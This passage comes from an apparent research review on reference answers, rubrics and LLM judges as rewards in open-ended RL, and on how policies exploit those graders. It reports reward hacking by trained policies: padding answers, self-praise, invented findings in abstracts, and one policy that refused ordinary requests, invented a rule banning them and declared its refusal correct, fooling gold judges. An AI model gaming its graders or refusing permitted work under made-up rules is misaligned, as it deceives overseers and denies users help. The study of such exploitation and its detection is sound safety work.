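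The final scores come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4. All DPO runs in the table start from the fine-tuned model. ROUGE and BERTScore measure text similarity to the reference, and ArmoRM is an unanchored reward model that other researchers trained on preference data.

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
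|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| + DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| + DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| + DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| + DPO with unanchored self-judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| + DPO with RefEval self-judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Giving the self-judge a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. DPO using the judge without a reference had already added 12 to 16 points to the fine-tuned model, so most of the improvement at this stage didn't depend on the reference.

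This experiment tested the quality of responses rather than resistance to exploitation. Each model gave all its verdicts before DPO began, so the policy had only one round in which to learn its judge's weaknesses. The final evaluators were also judge models, GPT-4o and a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but a policy that had learned some other style that judges overrate would still have scored higher. In Zhou's maths experiments, text that misled one judge often misled others too.

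Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. The reference-anchored judge still gave better results than the unanchored one, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. It is unclear why the two gains differ so much. With the weaker references, the final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of that drop came from fine-tuning the model to imitate those references rather than from using them in the judge.

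The benefit of a reference also depended on the task. Both models improved substantially on coding and maths. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably but Qwen gained less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well on open-ended tasks and that Llama gained more because it had been trained more extensively as an assistant, but with only two models this explanation is a guess.

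### Using the reference to set the scale

A judge can also score the reference as if it were another candidate. The policy's response then has to be about as good as the reference but doesn't have to resemble it.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, used this method to train models that search the web and write research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a reference report for each open-ended task. The judge sees both reports and marks each from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria, grouped under instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A weighted average gives each report an overall mark, and the comparison is

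score = policy's mark ÷ (policy's mark + reference's mark)

If the policy's report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.80, the score is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.80) ≈ 0.47. Xie and colleagues convert this score into one of five rewards. A score of 0.5 or more earns 1, a score below 0.425 earns 0, and scores in between earn 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This report earns 0.5. A report needs about 74% of the reference's mark to earn anything, and it gains nothing by exceeding the reference. That cap may reduce the incentive to keep pushing the judge's marks higher.

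A quarter of the final reward also depends on whether the cited web pages support the report's claims. This part shrinks if the report does badly on the main criteria, so good citations can't make up for a poor report.

Xie and colleagues arrived at this design after two others failed. They first had the judge mark each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, without a reference. About half of the reports scored close to 1, so the scores did little to separate good reports from bad ones. They then gave the judge a reference report from a stronger model and asked only which report was better. The policy's reports lost almost every time, so nearly all its rewards were zero and it had little to learn from.

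The first failure came in a preliminary calibration check, which tested whether the marks spread out enough to be useful. The scores were high without the policy having learned to raise them, so the check didn't test exploitation. Xie and colleagues blame the missing reference, but the final design also replaced the three-level scale with marks from 0 to 10, which may explain part of the improvement.

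The later training runs didn't test exploitation either. Reinforcement learning raised scores on two open-ended benchmarks, but one of them, DeepResearch Bench, uses the same four broad criteria as the reward. A policy that learned to satisfy those criteria superficially might score well on both the reward and DeepResearch Bench.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a list of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge then grades the policy's response against the list. In one version it checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

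reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

In one version, a response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one gets 1.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.65. In the other version, which gave the best results overall, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and returns a single mark from 1 to 10.

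A rubric can preserve what matters in the reference without requiring the same wording. For example, one medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. It also gives credit for explaining, in any wording, why a full correction would be dangerous.

The model that writes the rubric can also add requirements that aren't in the reference. For one chemistry question, the reference states only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric adds several criteria, including an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. That word comes from the question and seems to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers". A response that pointed out the mistake might lose marks for doing so.

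The most useful experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical conversations against rubrics written by doctors.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct mark, no reference | 23.9% |
| Direct mark, with reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
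| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The reference added 7.8 points when the judge scored responses directly and 3.9 points when it used a rubric. Using a rubric without a reference worked about as well as scoring directly with one, so rubrics and references seem to supply some of the same information. A better rubric writer can also partly make up for a missing reference. The score was 34.2% when GPT-4o, instead of the smaller o3-mini, wrote the rubrics without references.

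Small differences in these scores may not mean much. In another comparison, the paper reports 37.2% for what seems to be the same setup, in which o3-mini writes rubrics from references. The human-written rubrics may therefore be no worse than the model-written ones.

*Rubrics as Rewards* measured only the quality of responses, not how well the judge resisted exploitation. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final evaluator. It used different rubrics in the two roles, but any weakness in the judge that the policy had learned to exploit could have raised the final score too. Policies can exploit rubric judges, for example by satisfying the literal wording of a criterion without giving a good response.

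### Rewarding text similarity

The cheapest method uses no judge at all. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a response's short word sequences also appear in the reference. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of sequences that match, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also multiplies the score by a penalty if the response is shorter than the reference:

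penalty = e^(1 − reference length ÷ response length)

A response half as long as the reference keeps only e^(−1), or about 37%, of its score.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU predicts human preferences fairly well, even for open-ended text. On 889 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots, BLEU with five model-written references agreed with the human choice 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models agreed with it about 77% of the time, and always choosing the longer response matched it 65% of the time.

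BLEU worked better with good references. With one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it agreed with people more than 72% of the time, compared with 61% for one from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agreement was also lower with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses.

Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a reward model. Random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain wasn't just a side effect of training. On creative tasks, the model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU, 67.2 when trained with the reward model, and 60.4 when fine-tuned on references. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge on all of these benchmarks.

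Two co-authors checked for exploitation on a small scale by comparing 120 responses from the BLEU-trained policy with responses from the reward-model policy, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained response at least as good 67.5% of the time and the other 52.5%. This suggests that training with BLEU didn't lead to obviously worse text than training with the reward model. The comparison can't rule out exploitation that harmed both policies, or show whether quality would have fallen with more training.

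### A reference-anchored scorer and a policy that wrote too much

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, provide more direct evidence on exploitation. They trained PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model, on 19,000 rated examples to predict the quality of a response given a reference. They compared it with a reward model about 20 times its size that works without a reference, using each to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on questions and instructions that call for long answers.

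GPT-4 and four of the authors then rated the trained policies' responses from 1 to 5. The human ratings cover 150 prompts.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Unanchored reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

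The unanchored reward model gave higher scores to longer responses, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the length limit. GPT-4 rated these responses better than the untrained model's, but people rated them worse. With PrefBERT as the reward model, ratings from both GPT-4 and people rose.

The human ratings, the gold standard here, show that the policy exploited the unanchored scorer. GPT-4 did not detect this at all, which is a good reason to be cautious about the other results in this section that use a judge as the final evaluator.

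The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the two scorers also differed in training data, size and design. PrefBERT may simply have learned a weaker bias towards length. Retraining PrefBERT without the reference in its input would have been a better test.

Simple similarity rewards had little effect on the human ratings, although BLEU had worked well for Chang and colleagues. The references may explain the difference, since many in this study were casual answers from Reddit. The starting model was also already an instruction-tuned assistant, so it had less to gain from imitating them. Fine-tuning directly on the references made its responses much worse and sometimes taught it to say that it didn't know.

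### Using the policy's own probability of the reference

Some methods use the policy itself to measure how well its reasoning leads to the reference. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes a response, keeps its reasoning and replaces its final answer with the reference. It then calculates how likely the policy was to write each token (a word or word fragment) of the reference there. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the average without the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the average from 0.35 to 0.55, the reward is 0.20.

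Yu and colleagues use the ordinary average of the reference's token probabilities rather than the geometric mean, so one unexpected word doesn't dominate the reward. Suppose the reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, where the first is low because the policy would have used a synonym. If that probability rises to 0.05, the geometric mean goes from 0.18 to 0.32, but the ordinary average only goes from 0.54 to 0.55.

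Across seven reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 after this training, compared with 52.6 when a rule-based checker supplied the reward and 40.9 before training. These benchmarks all have known answers, and the study measured only quality. The method tolerates synonyms, but that doesn't show it would work for a poem or a message to a friend. For such tasks, good planning could lead to a fine response without making the particular reference more likely.

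### Training the judge to recognise references

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses references to train the judge during the run. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge learns to tell references from the policy's responses. The policy's reward is the judge's estimated probability that the response is a reference. The judge sees only the task and the response when grading, so it is an unanchored judge that has learned from references.

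The judge keeps learning as the policy changes. If it first distinguishes the policy's responses from the references by length, the policy learns to match that length, and the judge must rely on another difference. Ideally, the remaining differences increasingly concern quality.

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks with known answers, using exact checks that played no part in the reward and could therefore reveal exploitation. On four-digit multiplication, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy reached 94.9% accuracy with a 4B judge, compared with 93.8% when the exact check was the reward. On a harder arithmetic puzzle, a 1.7B policy scored 71.8% with a judge of its own size, 87.8% with a 32B judge, and 85.8% with the exact check as the reward. RAL can therefore resist exploitation on such tasks, but it may need a judge much larger than the policy.

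They also compared RAL with a frozen judge on an open-ended task. The policy had to write a plausible research abstract without being told the field. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each abstract beside a random real one and had to pick the real one. Haiku's prompt described the real abstracts as medical or biomedical. The policy earned a reward whenever Haiku picked the policy's abstract.

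The reward rose steadily, but the policy didn't learn to write biomedical abstracts. By the end, 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The policy had exploited the judge even though the judge could see a real example each time. With RAL and a Qwen3-14B judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early fall.

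This result provides little evidence about references that answer the same question as the policy. The real abstract was on an unrelated topic, so it gave Haiku an example of the format without indicating what the policy's abstract should contain. The two judges also differed in size and the form of their reward, so continued training may not explain the whole difference.

In the last experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only their titles. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one and tried to tell which was generated. Biomedical experts chose wrongly 44% of the time before the policy's RAL training and 55% after it, which is about what guessing would produce. Five language models chose wrongly at most 4% of the time before the training and 35% after it.

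These figures measure how closely the abstracts resemble real proposals, not their quality. Later in training, the abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as real proposals often do. But the policy was given only the title, so it must have made those findings up. The judge rewarded resemblance to a real proposal, and the invented findings increased it.

### When a good response differs from the reference

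Invented findings are an extreme example of rewarding imitation. A more common problem is that a grader with a reference may mark down a good response for differing from it. RefEval instructs the judge to discourage content that the reference doesn't contain. If the reference answer to a health question omits a useful warning, a response that includes the warning could lose to one that doesn't.

Shi and colleagues' results with GPT-4o as the judge suggest that this drawback is real. Another prompt they tested, RefMatch, tells the judge to pick the response most similar to the reference. GPT-4o agreed with people 84.6% of the time with RefMatch, compared with 86.8% without a reference and 87.6% with RefEval. GPT-4o had written the references, so they gave it no outside information. The 11 weaker judges agreed with people more often with RefMatch (77.7%) than without a reference (73.7%). Choosing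 the response most similar to a good one seems to be more accurate than relying on a weak judge's opinion, but less accurate than relying on a strong judge's.

The penalty for differing from a reference depends on how the grader uses it. Suppose a friend has failed a driving test, and the reference reply offers them a lift while another reply makes a joke. BLEU would give the joke a low score because it shares few words with the reference. A rubric that asked for warmth and encouragement would accept both replies, unless its writer had required the offer of a lift. A grader that scored the two replies separately could also rate the joke higher.

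But a looser comparison leaves more to the judge's own opinion, which the policy can learn to influence. For example, a judge can check whether a message offers a lift much more easily than whether it is warm. A reference might therefore protect open-ended training best when responses must match it closely, which is also when it is least fair to unusual responses. None of these studies tested that directly. A direct test would need a human check on the results of several training runs that used the same judge and references and differed only in how closely a response had to match.

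## How do models exploit graders of open-ended responses?

Policies exploit graders of open-ended responses mostly by writing longer answers. An answer that touches on every expected point can earn credit for points it only half makes, and few rubrics deduct marks for padding or false statements. Policies can also learn to praise their own work. In one experiment, a policy learned to refuse ordinary requests and justify the refusals so that the judge accepted them as correct. The stronger model checking for exploitation also failed to detect the problem.

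### Checking without an answer key

People are too slow to grade every stage of a training run, so the gold check on an open-ended task is usually a stronger model or a panel of models. These models may share the training judge's weaknesses. In the PrefBERT experiment, for example, GPT-4 gave high ratings to the overlong responses that people disliked.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared their gold check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with human experts. Medical and science experts had marked whether a response met a rubric criterion in about 6,400 cases. The panel members' agreement with the experts was between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a 100-point measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. Of the two judges used for training, GPT-4o-mini scored about 75 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.

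The panel therefore agreed with the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did, so when the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree about a criterion, the panel isn't clearly right. The experts had also marked ordinary responses from GPT-4 models, so their marks don't show how well the panel grades responses from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

A gold judge with a constant bias can still be useful. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that if a judge is always 10 points too harsh, its score curve is 10 points too low but still rises when responses improve. They therefore ignore the size of the gap between the two judges' scores and look for a period in which the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern.

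The argument fails if the gold judge's errors change along with the policy. If answers grow longer and the gold judge unfairly penalizes length, the gold score will fall even if quality does not. The gold score can also keep rising because the policy has learned to exploit both judges. A falling gold score is therefore decent evidence of exploitation, but a rising one is only weak evidence against it.

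### Scores that rise together and then diverge

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each response against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, so developers rarely train against such a judge.

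On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Meanwhile, the policy earned about 95% of the available reward on its science training questions and 98% on its medical ones.

Rubric dropout, a proposed remedy, removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All responses to the same question lose the same criteria, so they are still compared fairly. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and a policy can satisfy that criterion on every question by opening each answer with a tidy summary. With dropout, the criterion is sometimes removed, so this habit does not always earn reward.

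Dropping about half of the criteria slowed exploitation but didn't stop it. It raised the 8B policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria were kept.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. Keeping or removing them together lowers that to 50%, and this change raised the gold score a little further.

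### Credit for half-met criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes of exploitation. The judge may give credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

To study the first cause, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics were the same. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated

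exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. 14B and 32B policies trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini showed about the same rise as the 7B policy.

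Part of the rise may occur because a policy that has stopped improving earns few new credits on merit, so the judge's chance errors make up a larger share of them. But chance errors can't explain why the overall score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

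GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence reason for each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the reasons into types. Three types of error were about equally common. For example, if a criterion requires the driving-test message to offer a lift and suggest rebooking the test, a judge might give credit for the lift alone, mistake the words "next time" for a suggestion to rebook, or accept a general offer of help as an offer of a lift. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

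### A warning sign that needs no gold judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when a policy has stopped improving without asking another judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

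A gap of −0.2 means the typical token was e^(−0.2), or about 82%, as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to satisfy rubrics without seeing them, the gap moves towards zero.

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to tell when to stop training.

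This check measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect when following the rubric makes the answers worse.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even the medical policy trained with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, beat the untrained model only when the graders had the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from the two. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

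The models also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The medical answers became 2.8 times as long. In both subjects, answers made more factual claims as training went on, and more of those claims were wrong.

The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

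The 78.4% figure depends partly on the wording of the comparison prompt. In the prompt without a rubric, the researchers gave conciseness its own score and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A prompt that gave less weight to length might have produced a smaller reversal. The study also has no human comparison of whole answers and only one training run per setting.

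### Where the rubrics came from

The rubrics in that experiment came from RubricHub (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with model-written criteria. The model that wrote the criteria received a reference response for each question, with instructions to treat it as authoritative and to cover everything needed to recreate its strengths. The judge later received only the finished rubric.

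The policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was therefore exploiting a reward that already drew on references, so using a reference only to help write the rubric doesn't prevent exploitation. No run used rubrics written without references, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have been worse.

Turning a reference into a list of required points also loses information, because the list doesn't record how brief a good reference is or that it leaves out irrelevant material. A judge that saw the reference itself could notice that the policy's answer was three times as long, but none of these experiments tested whether it would mark the answer down.

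Li and colleagues tried adding penalties for mistakes. A policy trained with penalties scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for one trained without them, so they left penalties out. They attribute the lower score to the judge, which was poor at recognising when a penalty applied. HealthBench may also have been the wrong test. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about three-quarters of its weight rewards answers for what they include, so it would give little credit for avoiding padding.

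### Which judge makes answers grow

Some judges encourage long answers more than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using the same rubrics with five different judges. They then tested the trained policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

| Training judge | Average characters | Answers that reached the limit | HealthBench score |
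|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1,610 | 4% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% | 0.208 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, produced the longest answers. Its low score probably resulted from the token limit, which cut off most of those answers. In a test that allowed 8,192 tokens, all five policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339.

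A simple length penalty removed nearly all of the extra length from the GPT-4o-mini run without lowering its score. Length is one of the easier exploits to fix because a program can measure it. False claims are much harder to penalize because someone has to know they are false.

The researchers also trained a policy on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores. It scored 0.307, worse than the 0.338 achieved with DeepSeek alone. When the algorithm also ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. Such a filter can remove responses that exploit one judge, but not those that exploit both. GPT-4o-mini graded these tests, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

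### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge awarded the bonus, which was 1 if the response had a certain feature and 0 otherwise, so the researchers could track it separately from the rest of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, rewarding one of four features in each run. The table shows the step at which exploitation began, meaning that the bonus had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

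| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular output format | 301 | Not exploited |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues think the other two features were too rare at first for the policy to discover them in time.

To explain the differences in timing, they looked at the first 60 steps and compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor responses:

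odds ratio = odds of the feature in good responses ÷ odds of the feature in poor responses

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in good and poor responses. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 on instruction-following and 0.57 on health, so it appeared mostly in poor responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Particular words and blessing phrases had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, and exploitation began by step 116. A feature that appears in good responses becomes more common as the policy learns to produce those responses, as the word "Certainly" did in the arithmetic experiments.

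With only six exploited runs, other explanations remain possible. Going by Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, the most common feature should spread first, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature was initially.

Once exploitation began, the share of responses with the feature usually grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The output format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard to write. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

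The damage appeared on only some tests. The policy that learned to praise itself on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the untrained model. The self-praising policy also scored about 10 points below the unbiased one on an instruction-following test. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that test would have picked the wrong policy.

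### Finding exploitation in the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. The agent sees the questions, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began.

The best version of the monitor found exploitation in all six runs. Its estimate of the step where exploitation began was never more than six steps outside the range the researchers considered reasonable. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed exploitation in three runs. A single response that ends with a kind wish looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly all responses end that way.

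Each run had just one planted bias, and a real judge's biases would be harder to separate. All six runs also contained exploitation, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Judges that reason before scoring

One obvious remedy for judges that give credit too easily is to make them reason before they score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. The gold judge scored thousands of responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge's scores as the reward to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

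In the table, 100 would mean that a judge agreed perfectly with the gold judge on fixed responses. The last column describes the gold judge's scores for the policies at the end of training.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, taught to reason by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
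| 4B, taught to copy the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, taught to copy the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned nearly full marks from those judges while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses again poorly predicted the gold scores of policies trained with it. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B judge did, but training with it led to much better gold scores.

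The Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse requests, although the copied reasoning at first seemed to have solved the problem. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy replied that it couldn't help because of the platform's rules. It then wrote a line to mark the end of the response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers read more than 100 of its responses and found the same strategy throughout.

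The gold judge gave these responses high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt several times to add rules against this trick, but the judge still did not detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard. The policy was a small model that refused to do the creative writing tasks, yet it scored 89.6% on them, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The policy had learned to add requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 treated these as the user's requirements and marked the other response down for not meeting them.

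Only the judges that learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. One likely reason is that they also learned its blind spots, so tricks that worked on them worked on the gold judge too. The judges that learned to reason by trial and error would have had different weaknesses, which the gold judge didn't share. If so, the gold score rose because the gold judge was no longer an independent check on the reward.

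The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning protects a judge. In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the policy took longer to exploit a judge that reasoned than one that didn't, but it exploited both. Someone has to read the responses, because the problem in this experiment would have been obvious to anyone who read a handful of them but wouldn't have shown up in any judge's scores.

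### Writing the criteria first

*Rubrics as Rewards* used criteria written before training began. Some judges instead write their own criteria while grading. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (ICML 2026) finds that a judge that reads the response first tends to choose criteria that favor it, and the policy learns to exploit this with flashy or evasive answers. To prevent this, the judge writes its criteria from the question alone and then scores the response against them. The paper reports steadier training, less exploitation, and better answers on creative writing, safety and reasoning.

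The idea resembles commit-first judging, except that the judge commits to a standard instead of an answer. Commit-first judging works best when a program can compare two answers, but no program can check whether a message is warm, so the judge still has to apply its criteria to text that the policy wrote.

In Liu and colleagues' run with rubrics, the gold judge wrote the rubrics from the user's request alone, so no response could have influenced them, but the policies still exploited the judge. That judge didn't reason before scoring, and one that does might apply fixed criteria more carefully. Writing the criteria before seeing any response probably prevents one kind of exploitation but not others.

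### Better judgments and better policies

The format of the judge's verdict also affects what a policy learns. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on medical and science questions and varied how the judge graded each criterion. They compared, for example, true-or-false verdicts with marks from 0 to 10.

Training on marks produced a better policy than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's marks were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings where the researchers checked. They attribute the better policies to marks producing fewer ties. GRPO learns nothing when all the responses in a group are tied, so the policy could learn from more groups with marks, even though they were somewhat noisier.

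In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that a weak judge that starts with a mistaken criticism then gives a verdict to match it.

Most of these differences are small, often within the variation between repeated runs. The study measured only final quality, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and didn't track a gold score against the reward. A finer scale could still be easier to exploit in a longer run, because a policy can raise a mark from 6 to 7 in ways that would never turn a false verdict into a true one.

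### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reference on exploitation.

| Study | Role of the reference | Did the study vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Used to write the training rubrics | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Used to write the training rubrics | No |
| Li and colleagues | Used to write the training rubrics | Yes, along with the rubric writer's instructions |
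| Liu, Harrington and colleagues | Used to write the training rubrics | No |
| Wang and colleagues | None given to the judge | No |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | None | No |
| *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* | None, since the criteria come from the question alone | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Used to write the training rubrics | No |

Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether a reference answer helps a judge resist exploitation. When they gave the rubric writer a reference response and a set of writing principles, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 60.9 to 63.8. Because they added both at once, the reference's share of the gain is unknown. They also measured quality rather than exploitation.

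No published training experiment appears to have compared the same judge with and without a reference on open-ended tasks while also using an independent gold-standard check to track exploitation. *Rubrics as Rewards* and the RefEval experiments varied the reference but had no such check. The PrefBERT experiment had human ratings, but its two graders also differed in size and training.

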